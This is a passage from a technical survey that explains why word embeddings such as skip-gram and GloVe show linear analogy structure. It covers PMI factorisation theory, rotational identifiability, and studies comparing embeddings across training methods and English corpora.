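In skip-gram with negative sampling, the ideal dot product of a word vector and a context vector is the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI) minus the log of the number of random neighbours sampled per real one. With five random neighbours, a pair that occurs ten times as often as chance should get log 10 − log 5, or about 0.69. GloVe learns a free correction for each word, so its possible solutions include the PMI table as a special case.

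The result assumes the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its ideal value. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia table had about 36 billion cells, while two sets of 1,000-dimensional vectors hold about 380 million numbers. The vectors can't reproduce the table exactly, and the objective determines where the errors fall because it gives more weight to errors on frequent pairs than on rare ones. With five random neighbours per real one, skip-gram's objective value was 39% away from the ideal in 100 dimensions and 7% away in 1,000.

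Matching the shifted PMI table more closely doesn't always give better results. The table with its negative values set to zero comes within a millionth of the ideal score on skip-gram's training objective, yet it answered at most 47% of about 7,000 grammar analogies correctly, against 63% for skip-gram. Levy and Goldberg suspect that weighting explains the gap, because skip-gram gives frequent word pairs more influence and grammar questions depend on very common neighbours such as *the* and *had*.

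The counts are also a noisy estimate of how often words occur together in the language. *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings* (2026) points out that PMI is inflated for rare pairs. If two words each occur once among a billion pairs, and occur together, their PMI is log 10⁹, about 20.7, compared with 2.3 for a pair that occurs ten times as often as chance predicts. Another corpus of the same language might not contain the pair, and its PMI there would be minus infinity.

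### When equal tables imply a rotation

If two 300-dimensional embeddings of the same vocabulary give the same dot product for every pair of words, one is a rotation of the other. To show this, we can choose 300 words whose vectors in the first embedding are linearly independent and define a linear map that sends each vector to its counterpart in the second. The map preserves the dot products among these 300 vectors, and every vector in the space is a linear combination of them, so the map preserves all dot products and must be a rotation. Any other word's vector is determined by its dot products with the 300, which are the same in both embeddings, so the map sends that word to its counterpart too. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) use an argument of this kind in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*.

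Skip-gram doesn't satisfy the premise, however, because its objective leaves the dot products between two focus vectors free. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) writes out the consequence. Multiply every focus vector *v* by any invertible matrix *A*, and every neighbour vector *u* by the transpose of its inverse, and the products don't change:

(*vA*) · (*uA*⁻ᵀ) = *vAA*⁻¹*u*ᵀ = *v* · *u*

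*A* need not be a rotation. In the earlier four-word example, with king at (4, 0) and queen at (4, 2), the objective stays the same if the second axis is stretched tenfold for the word vectors and shrunk tenfold for the neighbour vectors. The four words still form an exact parallelogram, but the cosine between king and queen falls from 0.89 to 0.20. In 300 dimensions, *A* has 45,149 free parameters beyond rotation and overall scaling.

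Two equally good solutions for one corpus can thus have the same parallel differences and still fit badly after the best rotation. Carrington and colleagues argue that when one embedding outscores another on a word similarity benchmark, the cause may be an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions. They suggest adding a condition that leaves only rotations free, such as requiring the matrix of word vectors times its own transpose to equal the identity. Using one set of vectors for both words and contexts has the same effect. Ordinary skip-gram uses neither constraint, but its objective doesn't favour either set of vectors, so actual runs may differ by something closer to a rotation than the mathematics guarantees.

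### Constant ratios, random walks and paraphrases

None of this explains why the differences are parallel in the first place. The oldest explanation is the one behind GloVe. Pennington and colleagues reasoned that if king is to queen as man is to woman, then for every word χ in the vocabulary

P(χ | king) / P(χ | queen) ≈ P(χ | man) / P(χ | woman)

Both sides should be near 1 for *food*, above 1 for *he* and below 1 for *dress*. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved that when skip-gram reproduces its table exactly, equal ratios and parallel differences are the same condition. The logarithm of the left side is PMI(χ, king) − PMI(χ, queen), which is the dot product of χ's neighbour vector with king − queen. Equal ratios for every χ therefore mean that

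*u*χ · [ (king − queen) − (man − woman) ] = 0

for every neighbour vector *u*χ. Since the neighbour vectors span the whole space, the bracket must be zero.

Under further assumptions, including that each word's neighbour vector is a scaled copy of its focus vector, PMI(*x*, *y*) + log P(*x*, *y*) should be the same for every pair in a relation. Across 14 relations in Wikipedia, the more this sum varied within a relation, the lower the analogy accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70. Accuracy also depended heavily on frequency. Common countries and their capitals, which typically co-occurred about 3,400 times, scored 95.4%, while countries and their currencies, which typically co-occurred 19 times, scored 9.2%. Both scores exclude the question words as possible answers. For a rare pair, a small change in the counts changes the sum a lot, so the vector offsets for the same relation could be parallel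 in one English corpus and not in another.

The theory's weak point is its assumption that word vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly. When Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) fitted vectors to a PMI table in *RAND-WALK*, the average error was 17%. An analogy combines several dot products, and the right answer's lead over the runner-up is usually smaller than that error, so the errors could easily have destroyed the pattern. The theory also traces the pattern to constant ratios between co-occurrence counts without explaining why those ratios are constant.

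Arora and colleagues tried to explain why the errors do so little harm. They describe a text as a slow random walk. At each point it has a topic vector *c*, which drifts a little from word to word, and the word *w* appears with probability proportional to exp(*c* · *v*w). Two words co-occur often if the same topics favour both. If the word vectors are isotropic, meaning spread evenly in all directions, then the sum that turns these quantities into probabilities is nearly the same number *Z* for every topic. Averaging over topics in *D* dimensions gives

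log P(*w*) ≈ ‖*v*w‖² / 2*D* − log *Z*

log P(*w*, *w*′) ≈ ‖*v*w + *v*w′‖² / 2*D* − 2 log *Z*

Subtracting the individual log-probabilities from the joint log-probability gives PMI(*w*, *w*′) ≈ *v*w · *v*w′ / *D*. This approximation also holds for low-dimensional vectors, where Levy and Goldberg's argument doesn't apply.

Every word in the vocabulary supplies one noisy equation for the difference king − queen. The paper's Wikipedia vocabulary had 68,430 words, so 300-dimensional vectors would give 68,430 equations for 300 unknowns, and most of the noise averages out. The paper's theorem implies that, with *D* dimensions and *n* words, this multiplies the relative error by about √(*D*/*n*), which here is 0.07. Some of the assumptions held when tested. Over 1,000 random topic vectors, the normalising sum mostly stayed within 10% of its mean, and the squared length of a word's vector correlated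 at 0.75 with the logarithm of its frequency.

The main objection is to the theorem's assumption of isotropy. Ethayarajh and colleagues reject it, citing a 2017 study by Mimno and Thompson that found skip-gram vectors are not evenly spread. The theorem also assumes that each relation already has roughly constant ratios. It explains how parallel differences remain after compression, but not where they come from.

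Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, trace linear structure to paraphrase. They say that *king* paraphrases the set {man, royal} if the words found near *king* are distributed like the words found where *man* and *royal* occur together. They prove that *king*'s row of the PMI table then equals the sum of the rows for *man* and *royal*, plus error terms for how imperfect the paraphrase is and how far *man* and *royal* are from occurring independently. If *queen* also paraphrases {woman, royal}, the difference between the rows for *king* and *man* equals the difference between the rows for *queen* and *woman*, up to those errors.

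The proof covers the full, uncompressed table, which fits the finding that raw count tables can also solve analogies. For word2vec, Allen and Hospedales assume, without proving it, that compression approximately preserves sums of rows. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that there is no systematic evidence that paraphrases and parallel differences go together in a corpus. That seems right, and it is a serious gap because the errors are explicit and researchers could measure them.

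### Words as lists of attributes

In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) model each word as a list of *d* yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or plural, coded +1 and −1. Psychologists have long described word meanings as lists of features. In the model, the frequency with which two words co-occur is the frequency expected by chance, multiplied by one factor for each attribute. In the simplest version, the factor is 1 + *s* if the words agree on the attribute and 1 − *s* if they disagree, where *s* is the attribute's strength.

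As an illustration, take two attributes, royalty with strength 0.5 and gender with strength 0.2. *Man* and *woman* agree on royalty and disagree on gender, so they co-occur 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as often as chance, and their PMI is log 1.2 = 0.18. The full PMI table is:

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.59 | 0.18 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| woman | 0.18 | 0.59 | −0.92 | −0.51 |
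| king | −0.51 | −0.92 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| queen | −0.92 | −0.51 | 0.18 | 0.59 |

Subtracting the row for *man* from the row for *king* gives (−1.10, −1.10, 1.10, 1.10). Subtracting *woman* from *queen* gives the same four numbers. Without the logarithm the two differences would be (−1.2, −0.8, 1.2, 0.8) and (−0.8, −1.2, 0.8, 1.2), which are not parallel.

The general argument allows one value of an attribute to be rarer than the other. A symmetric factor for two words with values *a* and *b* can take only three values (both +1, both −1, or mixed), so three coefficients always describe its logarithm exactly:

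δ + η(*a* + *b*) + γ*ab*

Adding up the attributes gives the PMI of words *i* and *j*, where *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are their values on attribute *k* and δ now stands for the sum of the constants:

PMI(*i*, *j*) = δ + Σ ηₖ*a*ₖ + Σ ηₖ*b*ₖ + Σ γₖ*a*ₖ*b*ₖ

This expression is linear in each word's attributes, plus a bilinear term that multiplies matching attributes. Switching attribute *k* of word *i* from −1 to +1 changes the cell by 2(ηₖ + γₖ*b*ₖ), regardless of word *i*'s other attributes. Adding the royal attribute therefore changes the rows for *man* and *woman* by the same amount, so the analogy holds exactly, whatever the attributes' strengths.

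The same holds in the compressed vectors, which are built from the table's eigenvectors. Each eigenvector has one number *p*ᵢ per word and adds λ*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ to cell (*i*, *j*), where λ is its eigenvalue. The table is the sum of these contributions. An embedding with *K* dimensions keeps the *K* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and uses √λ · *p*ᵢ as a coordinate of word *i*. In the attribute model, at most *d* + 1 eigenvalues are nonzero, however many words there are. If both values of every attribute are equally common, the corresponding eigenvectors are the attributes, plus one that is constant over all words and cancels when one word vector is subtracted from another.

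In the four-word example, royalty has eigenvalue 2.20 and gender 0.81. A one-dimensional embedding keeps only royalty, so *king* and *queen* land on the same point. The second dimension separates them, and the four words form a rectangle at (±0.74, ±0.45). Without the logarithm, the table has a further eigenvector, the product of royalty and gender, which is +1 for *man* and *queen* and −1 for *woman* and *king*. This eigenvector distorts the rectangle. With many attributes of very different strengths, some of these products have larger eigenvalues than the weaker attributes. Korchinski and colleagues also got better analogies from the logarithm than from the raw ratios on Wikipedia counts.

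Real co-occurrence tables contain errors, but these should have little effect on the leading patterns. An attribute affects every row, so its eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of words. Independent errors mostly cancel, so the largest eigenvalue they produce grows only with the square root of that number. With 12 attributes there are 4,096 possible words, and an attribute with γ = 0.2 has an eigenvalue of about 819. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 in each cell, five times as large as γ, produce eigenvalues of at most about 128. Keeping too many dimensions does harm, though, because the extra ones contain only noise. In the model, the analogies break down at a dimension that depends on the noise level.

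Most combinations of attributes have no word in any language, so Korchinski and colleagues also deleted words at random. As long as the remaining words far outnumber the attributes, the attributes stay nearly uncorrelated across them, and the eigenvalues only shrink in proportion to the number of words. In a test with 12 attributes and random noise, keeping 15% of the words removed over 97% of the table, but the analogies were still excellent from 12 dimensions up. The same reasoning applies to deleting every direct pairing in a relation, such as *king* with *queen*, since that changes one cell per row. The gaps in real vocabularies aren't random. English has many words for royal people and none for royal vegetables, so its attributes are correlated in a way that this test doesn't cover.

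The model conflicts with the random-walk account on one point, the assumption that word vectors are spread evenly in all directions. If they were, the PMI table would have *D* equal eigenvalues. On Wikipedia the eigenvalues vary widely, and the leading eigenvectors have recognisable meanings. Korchinski and colleagues conclude that the even spread is the wrong starting point. This objection weakens the account of how text arises more than it weakens the averaging argument, which needs only that no direction be much weaker than the typical one. In the vectors that Arora and colleagues trained, the smallest singular value was 11 and the root mean square was 34.3, which is uneven but enough for their theorem.

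Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't fit words with several senses, like *bank*, or attributes nested inside one another. The larger assumption is that attributes act independently, because the constant ratios follow directly from it. This is more plausible for some relations than others. Plural endings probably affect the neighbouring words in much the same way for every noun, but being a capital may affect the words around *Paris* and *Canberra* rather differently. This may be why inflections did so much better than facts about the world in Fournier and colleagues' comparison with scrambled pairs.

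### Which directions training learns first

Levy and Goldberg's result leaves open which compressed version of the PMI table skip-gram learns. The standard least-squares compression is a poor guess. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) compared 200-dimensional embeddings of 10,000 words, all built from the same 2 billion words of Wikipedia. Word2vec solved 68.0% of the analogies, and the PMI table compressed by least squares solved 8.4%. As a pair's count approaches zero, its PMI goes to minus infinity, so least squares mostly fits pairs that hardly ever occur.

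They replaced word2vec's objective with a close approximation that they could solve, used one set of vectors for both roles, and weighted all cells equally. Training then becomes a least-squares fit to a different table:

*M*\*(*i*, *j*) = ( P(*i*, *j*) − P(*i*)P(*j*) ) / ( ½ ( P(*i*, *j*) + P(*i*)P(*j*) ) )

*M*\* is almost equal to PMI for pairs that occur together about as often as chance predicts. At 1.1 times chance, both are about 0.095. But *M*\* never goes below −2, even for pairs that never occur together. Vectors made by compressing *M*\* directly scored 66.3% on the analogies. The best *D*-dimensional vectors are its top *D* eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, and they are unique up to rotation. This requires only the top *D* eigenvalues to be positive, and Karkada and colleagues find that they easily are. It therefore avoids Allen and Hospedales's objection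 that a single set of vectors can't reproduce a PMI table because real PMI tables have negative eigenvalues.

If the vectors start small, training learns the eigenvectors one at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalue. Learning a direction with eigenvalue λ takes time (1/λ) · ln(λ/*s*²), where *s* is its initial size, so training may stop before weak directions appear. On Wikipedia, the first three directions corresponded to biography, government and geography. Combinations of such directions produce the relations between words. For example, the difference between *went* and *going* depended mostly on a few leading directions, many of them related to history or change over time. As training added directions, this difference first became clearer and then became harder to distinguish from noise.

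In the idealised solution, chance affects only the orientation of the embedding, but real runs with different seeds also disagree about which words are neighbours. This disagreement presumably comes from the random sampling of word pairs and the larger starting values in ordinary word2vec, which the idealisation leaves out.

The leading eigenvectors don't always produce parallel differences. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied words that lie along a continuum, such as months. How often two months co-occur depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and the eigenvectors of a table with this pattern are sine and cosine waves. The strongest pair places the months on a circle. The step from January to February then points opposite to the step from July to August, so an analogy built on "next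 month" fails even though the arrangement is regular and a rotation would preserve it. Many other words reinforce the circle, since *ski* tends to appear near December and *beach* near August. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies a similar analysis to categories nested inside one another.

### From the table to the language

Once the settings are fixed, the corpus affects these embeddings only through its table of co-occurrence counts, so their linear structure comes from that table and not from the software. The method still matters a great deal because a bad compression can lose the structure, as the 8.4% result for plain PMI shows.

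However, the table comes from one corpus, so it reflects that corpus's subject matter and chance as well as the regularities of the language. The perturbation argument covers most of the chance errors but not a difference in subject matter, which shifts many cells in the same direction. Suppose a vocabulary has 10,000 words, and a news corpus raises the PMI between any two of 500 sports words by 0.2. This changes 0.25% of the table and adds a pattern with eigenvalue 100, while independent errors of the same size in every cell would produce eigenvalues of only about 40.

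The leading directions on Wikipedia looked like encyclopedia topics, and a corpus of novels might not have geography among its top three. Plurals and past tenses are more likely to recur, since they affect a large share of the words in any English text. The structure in an embedding reflects the language only to the extent that the leading directions of its co-occurrence table recur in the tables of other corpora, and we can't tell which ones do from a single corpus.

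## Changing the method against changing the text within English

If linear structure comes from the co-occurrence counts, a rotation should align the embeddings that two programs produce from the same text. Embeddings that one program produces from two texts should align only as far as the two sets of counts agree. These predictions are easiest to test within English, because each word is its own translation and dictionary errors can't arise. Dev and colleagues ran both comparisons in 2018 and later revised the paper, and Dev returned to them in a chapter of the 2020 thesis.

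### How large the mismatches are

Their default corpus was a dump of the English Wikipedia with 4.57 billion tokens (running words). Every embedding had 300 dimensions, and every comparison used the 100,000 most frequent words in that dump. To vary the method, they trained GloVe, word2vec and a reduced count table on this corpus, with a window of five words on each side. Their count table is cruder than a PMI table because it doesn't correct for neighbours that are common everywhere. Each cell is the number of times a neighbour occurs near the word, divided by the word's count.

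To vary the text, they compared their Wikipedia GloVe vectors with three sets of pretrained GloVe vectors that they downloaded. One set was trained on Wikipedia plus Gigaword, a news archive, and the other two on Common Crawl, a scrape of the web.

| Space fitted to GloVe on Wikipedia | Tokens | What changed | Scale fitted? | RMSE | Equivalent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, same Wikipedia | 4.57 billion | Method | Yes | 3.68 | 0.21 |
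| Reduced counts, same Wikipedia | 4.57 billion | Method | Yes | 4.12 | 0.24 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and news | 6 billion | Text | No | 4.56 | 0.26 |
| GloVe, smaller web crawl | 42 billion | Text | No | 5.17 | 0.30 |
| GloVe, larger web crawl | 840 billion | Text | No | 6.15 | 0.35 |

The thesis repeats these errors unchanged.

To put an RMSE of 4 in context, Dev and colleagues first rotated, shifted and rescaled a copy of the Wikipedia space and fitted it back, which left a rounding error of about 10⁻¹⁴. Then they added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of a copy. The error grew in proportion to the noise, from about 2 at σ = 0.1 to about 5 at σ = 0.3. This is expected, since noise of size σ in each of 300 coordinates moves a vector by about σ√300, or 17.3σ. The last column of the table is therefore the error divided by 17.3.

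Whether such noise is large depends on how long the word vectors are. The thesis gives the lengths of eight vectors in the Wikipedia GloVe space, from 4.1 for *haymaker* to 9.7 for *talk*. Noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 4.3, which is less than half the length of the vector for *talk* and slightly more than that of the vector for *haymaker*. When Dev and colleagues added noise to only 10% of the words, the error was about a third as large, so the same RMSE can come from a modest error in every word or a large error in a few.

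For word2vec and GloVe, the scale factors give a better measure. Fitting in each direction gives two factors, and their product is the share of the squared length that the fit accounts for. (In the four-word example, 0.905 × 1.086 = 0.983, and the leftover share was 0.017.) Between word2vec and GloVe the factors were about 0.25 and 3, so the fit accounts for roughly 75% and leaves 25%. Because these factors are rounded, the leftover could be anywhere from about 10% to 40%. The factors for the count table, 25 and 0.011, would leave over 70%. That is inconsistent with the count table's error being only slightly larger than word2vec's onto the same target, so at least one of those numbers is probably a mistake.

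### What carries over after the rotation

Dev and colleagues also tested whether one embedding can substitute for the other. In the similarity tests, they took the first word of each pair from one space and the second word from the other, then correlated the cosines with human ratings. In the analogy tests, they computed king − man + woman in one space and looked for *queen* among the nearest words in the other. The scores below are from the thesis and were computed using a rotation without scaling or centring.

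| Test | GloVe, Wikipedia | word2vec, Wikipedia | word2vec to GloVe | GloVe, smaller web crawl | Wikipedia to web crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim, 353 pairs | 0.623 | 0.659 | 0.624 | 0.630 | 0.618 |
| SimLex, 999 pairs | 0.296 | 0.342 | 0.278 | 0.372 | 0.343 |
| Grammar analogies | 0.587 | 0.582 | 0.501 | 0.625 | 0.566 |
| Meaning analogies | 0.691 | 0.722 | 0.624 | 0.741 | 0.676 |

Before the rotation, none of these cross-space scores was above 0.07, and the analogy scores were practically zero. Afterwards, they were close to the scores for each space alone. The pattern is less clear on two older similarity tests with only 65 and 30 pairs, where the Wikipedia and web-crawl vectors already scored 0.36 and 0.26 against human ratings without alignment. The 30-pair test also gave 0.868 between word2vec and GloVe, higher than either space alone. Scores on tests this small are noisy,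 so the larger tests are more reliable.

They then averaged the two aligned vectors for each word. With GloVe and word2vec trained on the same Wikipedia text, the averaged vectors beat both originals on every test. The SimLex score rose to 0.368 and the score on meaning analogies to 0.759, above the 0.713 that word2vec reaches with 100 billion tokens of Google News. The 2018 results swap the two analogy labels for this experiment, and the thesis corrects them. Across three such combinations and six tests, the averaged vectors scored below the better original only once, with 0.609 against 0.618 on grammar analogies.

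A natural explanation for the gain from averaging is that each embedding consists of a shared part plus its own errors. Averaging the two embeddings keeps the shared part and, if the errors are independent and equally large, halves the error variance. If this explanation is right, some of the mismatch left after rotation is noise rather than a difference in structure. But the gain doesn't prove this, because the two methods might also be good at different things.

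Dev and colleagues conclude that GloVe and word2vec contain common linear structure, "inherent to the underlying language (and dataset)", and that changing the method has less effect than changing the text. The claim is stronger in the thesis, where the text "(and likely its size)" has a "much larger effect".

### Language or dataset

The phrase "language (and dataset)" combines two possible sources of the structure. GloVe and word2vec were trained on the same 4.57 billion tokens of Wikipedia, so any peculiarities of that text could affect both. A match between the two spaces is evidence that the structure doesn't come from the training method. It doesn't show whether the shared counts reflect English as a whole or only Wikipedia, since the two methods would agree equally well in either case.

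Only the text comparisons bear on the language. Their carry-over scores are more useful than their errors, because Dev and colleagues ran no shuffled control, so we don't know what RMSE a rotation fitted to the wrong word pairs would leave. Generic geometry can't easily produce a correlation with human ratings, or place *queen* near the right point among 100,000 words. When an analogy starts in the Wikipedia vectors and is completed in the web-crawl vectors, 68% of the meaning questions are still answered correctly, which is the best evidence in the paper for structure that isn't peculiar to one corpus.

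This is still not clean evidence, because a large web crawl may well include copies of Wikipedia pages. The analogy scores also share a weakness of the test, since *queen* may land near the computed point simply because it was already close to *king*. Overfitting is hardly a concern, even though Dev and colleagues fitted the rotation on the same words they tested, because a rotation in 300 dimensions has only 44,850 degrees of freedom and was fitted to 30 million numbers (100,000 words with 300 dimensions each).

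### Does the text really matter more?

The errors in the first table aren't like for like. Dev and colleagues fitted a scale factor when the method changed, because word2vec and GloVe vectors have very different lengths, and left it out when only the text changed. Fitting a scale can only lower the error, so this choice flatters the method comparisons. We can estimate by how much. If *s* is the best scale factor and *L* is the root mean square length of the vectors that it multiplies, then

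(RMSE without scaling)² = (RMSE with scaling)² + *L*²(1 − *s*)²

For the news-and-Wikipedia error to drop from 4.56 to word2vec's 3.68, *L*(1 − *s*) would have to be about 2.7 in absolute value. With vectors about 7 long, the best scale would be around 0.6 or 1.4, which is conceivable. The larger web crawl would need a scale of about 0.3 or 1.7 to drop from 6.15 to 3.68, which seems unlikely for two runs of the same program. Adding the missing scale factor could therefore reverse the closest comparison, but probably not the ranking as a whole.

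The texts themselves are a bigger problem because they differ in size, register and overlap all at once. The errors rise with size, from 6 to 42 to 840 billion tokens, and size also matters on its own. *Predicting Embedding Reliability in Low-Resource Settings Using Corpus Similarity Measures* (2022) summarises earlier work by Antoniak and Mimno, who compared four algorithms on six data sets and found corpus size to be one of several sources of variation. Dev and colleagues' experiments with smaller slices of Wikipedia also produced errors of around 4.

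One result is hard to explain by register. The two web crawls differ from each other by 5.51, more than the 5.17 between Wikipedia and the smaller crawl. If the kind of text were driving the errors, the two crawls should be closer to each other than either is to Wikipedia. The vectors from the larger crawl fit every other space badly (6.15, 6.88 and 5.51), as they would if their typical length were different. Fitting a scale would have checked this. The downloaded vectors may also come from runs with a different window or other settings, so "changing the text" may have changed some of the method too.

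The thesis adds a breakdown by word frequency that complicates the ranking further.

| Word | Occurrences in Wikipedia | Length of GloVe vector | Error, Wikipedia to smaller web crawl | Error, word2vec to GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talk | 187,513,532 | 9.68 | 8.61 | 12.46 |
| november | 2,340,726 | 7.85 | 5.26 | 8.61 |
| man | 1,035,008 | 8.65 | 4.25 | 5.16 |
| statistical | 83,531 | 5.89 | 4.63 | 5.10 |
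| bubbles | 11,200 | 5.46 | 4.66 | 3.77 |
| skateboard | 3,804 | 5.67 | 5.71 | 3.89 |
| emoji | 1,761 | 6.09 | 6.78 | 2.40 |
| haymaker | 705 | 4.11 | 5.95 | 1.57 |

Changing the method gives the larger error for the four most common words, while changing the text does for the four rarest. Eight words are a small sample, but the pattern is regular and has a plausible explanation. A rare word's vector is based on few contexts, and a different corpus supplies different ones. *Emoji* appears 1,761 times in this Wikipedia, and a web crawl presumably has many more uses of it, in different contexts. Two programs trained on the same 1,761 uses have much less reason to produce different vectors.

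The overall RMSE weights every word equally, and nearly all of the 100,000 words are far rarer than *man*, so the finding that text matters more than method applies mostly to uncommon words. For *skateboard*, *emoji* and *haymaker*, the mismatch between the Wikipedia and web-crawl vectors is longer than the Wikipedia vector itself. The same is true of *talk* and *november* when the method changes instead of the text.

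*Talk* makes up about one in every 24 tokens of the corpus, far more than in any ordinary English text. It probably comes from the label of Wikipedia's discussion pages, which would recur millions of times in a raw dump. That would make its frequency a feature of the dataset, and both programs learned from it.

The carry-over scores rank the two changes in the opposite order from the errors. With a rotation alone, moving from word2vec to GloVe on the same Wikipedia text lowered the score by about 8 points on the grammar analogies and 7 on the meaning analogies, measured against the weaker of the two spaces. Moving from Wikipedia to the smaller web crawl lowered it by about 2 points on each. Adding a scale factor to both comparisons narrows the difference without reversing it. With centring as well, the method change scores higher on the meaning analogies, 0.697 to 0.688, but still lower on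 grammar. RMSE includes every kind of mismatch, even differences in vector length that don't affect cosines, so a space can have a larger error and still preserve the relations between words better.

On the 10,000 most frequent words, the rotation reached a WordSim correlation of 0.612 between Wikipedia and web vectors, compared with 0.269 for a more flexible general linear map. However, Dev and colleagues wrote their own version of the linear map method and say they spent little time tuning it.

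### Other comparisons within English

Grave, Joulin and Berthet (2018), in *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes*, got the opposite ranking. They trained embeddings with fastText on 100 million words of 2007 news and varied the training conditions. After the best rotation, two runs with different random seeds were 6.09 apart. Training the second model on the next 100 million words of the same news crawl raised the distance to 7.87. Changing the window from two words to ten gave 11.15. The largest distance, 16.01, came from swapping skip-gram for CBOW, the other version of word2vec, which predicts a word from its neighbours.

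Their distances aren't on the same scale as Dev and colleagues' errors, and they mention no scale factor, so a difference in vector length would make the method comparison less reliable. But they include a seed comparison, which the 2018 paper lacks. Changing only the random seed produced more than three quarters of the distance found between the two sets of news text. New text of the same kind makes little difference, while a wider window makes a much larger one. The disagreement with Dev and colleagues is then less surprising, because Dev and colleagues replaced an encyclopedia with 840 billion tokens of web text, while this study replaced a year's news with more news from the same crawl.

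The overlap between a word's nearest neighbours in two embeddings can be measured without rotating either one, and it depends slightly more on the text than on the method. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* uses a regression to predict this overlap for word2vec, GloVe and a reduced PMI table. The regression covers 2,521 words that occur in all seven of the paper's English corpora: five sections of the *New York Times*, the five combined, and the proceedings of the European Parliament. An average noun kept about 30% of its neighbours. Matching the text domain had a weight of 0.91 in the regression, and matching the algorithm had a weight of 0.78.

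Those two weights are comparable in that both features are yes or no, but the regression also includes the overlap between the two vocabularies, with a weight of 1.01. Two embeddings from the same text share their whole vocabulary, so that weight probably includes part of the effect of the text. The regression explains only 30% of the variation. The newspaper sections are also tiny compared with the texts in the other studies (the US news section has about 370,000 words), so chance could have had a large effect on the results. The sections still agreed better with the combined newspaper text than with the much larger parliamentary text, so size didn't determine which texts agreed best.

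Wang and Li (2020), in *Blind signal decomposition of various word embeddings*, split pairs of embeddings into a part that both share and a part peculiar to each. Their word2vec vectors from Twitter shared 72.5% of their variance with word2vec vectors from Google News and 72.1% with GloVe vectors from Twitter, so changing the text and changing the method had about the same effect. The GloVe vectors from Twitter shared 95.3% of their variance with word2vec vectors from Twitter and 83.1% with GloVe vectors from Wikipedia and news, so for them changing the method had much less effect than changing the text.

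The 95.3% is weaker evidence of the corpus's importance than Wang and Li suggest. The shared part took up 172 of the GloVe vectors' 200 dimensions, so it would have covered most of the variance almost regardless of what was in it. In the comparison between texts it took up only 123. Their decomposition also lets each space stretch the shared directions, which a rotation doesn't. And the two Twitter corpora are different, since word2vec was trained on 400 million tweets and GloVe on 2 billion.

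### Aligning English with itself without a dictionary

Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018), in *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, report a result that at first seems to be strong evidence against any shared structure between methods. They drew two non-overlapping samples from the English Wikipedia, each with more than 400 million tokens, and trained embeddings on them with five methods: skip-gram, CBOW, GloVe, fastText and a reduced PMI table. They then aligned the spaces without using the known matches between English words, applying the adversarial method that Conneau and colleagues had built for translation.

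When two embeddings were trained with the same method on different samples, between 99.2% and 99.7% of the 1,500 test words were nearest to themselves in the other embedding. When the methods differed, the figure was 0.0% for all ten pairs, including pairs trained on the same sample.

A good rotation existed in all ten of those cases, but the adversarial search didn't find it. Ordinary Procrustes alignment, fitted on 5,000 known words, matched between 96.7% and 99.9% of the test words correctly.

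These near-perfect retrieval scores are compatible with the large errors that Dev and colleagues measured. Suppose a word's vector has length 6 and the mismatch after rotation behaves like their noise at σ = 0.25, which has length 4.3. The cosine between the word's two vectors is then 6/√(6² + 4.3²), or about 0.81. For a close neighbour that had a cosine of 0.7 with the word, the cosine drops to about 0.57 ± 0.03. The word's own vector is still clearly the closest match, because random noise in 300 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the other vectors. Retrieval within English thus shows that each word kept its place in the space, but it is a poor test of finer structure, such as whether plural differences stayed parallel.

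The search failed because adversarial training starts with the two clouds of points unrotated, and clouds from different methods have different shapes. Hartmann and colleagues measured how far each method's vectors lean in a common direction by taking their average dot product with the mean vector. It was 4.30 for CBOW, 0.30 for fastText and close to zero for the others. GloVe also arranges its words by frequency, with rare words pointing away from the mean. The network trained to tell the two clouds apart succeeded almost at once, and training never produced a good map.

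Hartmann and colleagues set the vectors to equal lengths and centred them, but precision stayed at zero. They also tried different fastText settings, which didn't easily reproduce the failure. Their remaining explanation is that differences between methods create many false solutions in the search, but they offer it more as a challenge to other researchers than as a finding.

Grave and colleagues' experiments support the idea that the search was at fault. They also aligned their English embeddings without using the known matches, but chose the starting point more carefully. They looked for the word matching that made the two spaces' tables of dot products agree best, and allowed a word to be matched partly to several others. Allowing these fractional matchings removes the false solutions where the search could get stuck. They fitted a rotation to the fractional matching, then improved it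 in small steps, each time pairing up a random batch of words under the current rotation and adjusting the rotation to fit those pairs.

Aligning skip-gram with CBOW embeddings matched 59% of the scored words correctly from a random starting point and 98.5% from one based on fractional matching. The fractional matching alone got none of those words right, but it gave the rotation roughly the right direction. Both embeddings came from the fastText program, which makes this an easier case than aligning GloVe with a count table, so the same method may not work for all ten of Hartmann and colleagues' pairs.

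The successful alignments between spaces built with the same method also need re-examining, because some of the geometry that lets them align without a dictionary may come from the shared program. Adversarial training compares the overall distributions of vectors in the two spaces, and the software affects those distributions. Two GloVe runs, for example, treat rare words the same way whatever the training text, which may help guide the search to the right rotation.

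## Experiments that edit, shrink or replace the training text

Changing one thing in a corpus and retraining the embeddings isolates the effect of that change better than comparing Wikipedia with a web crawl, since the two differ in several ways at once. Researchers have deleted sentences, added nonsense and trained on smaller samples. They have also swapped in text from other periods and registers, though that changes several things at once.

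### Deleting every example of a relation

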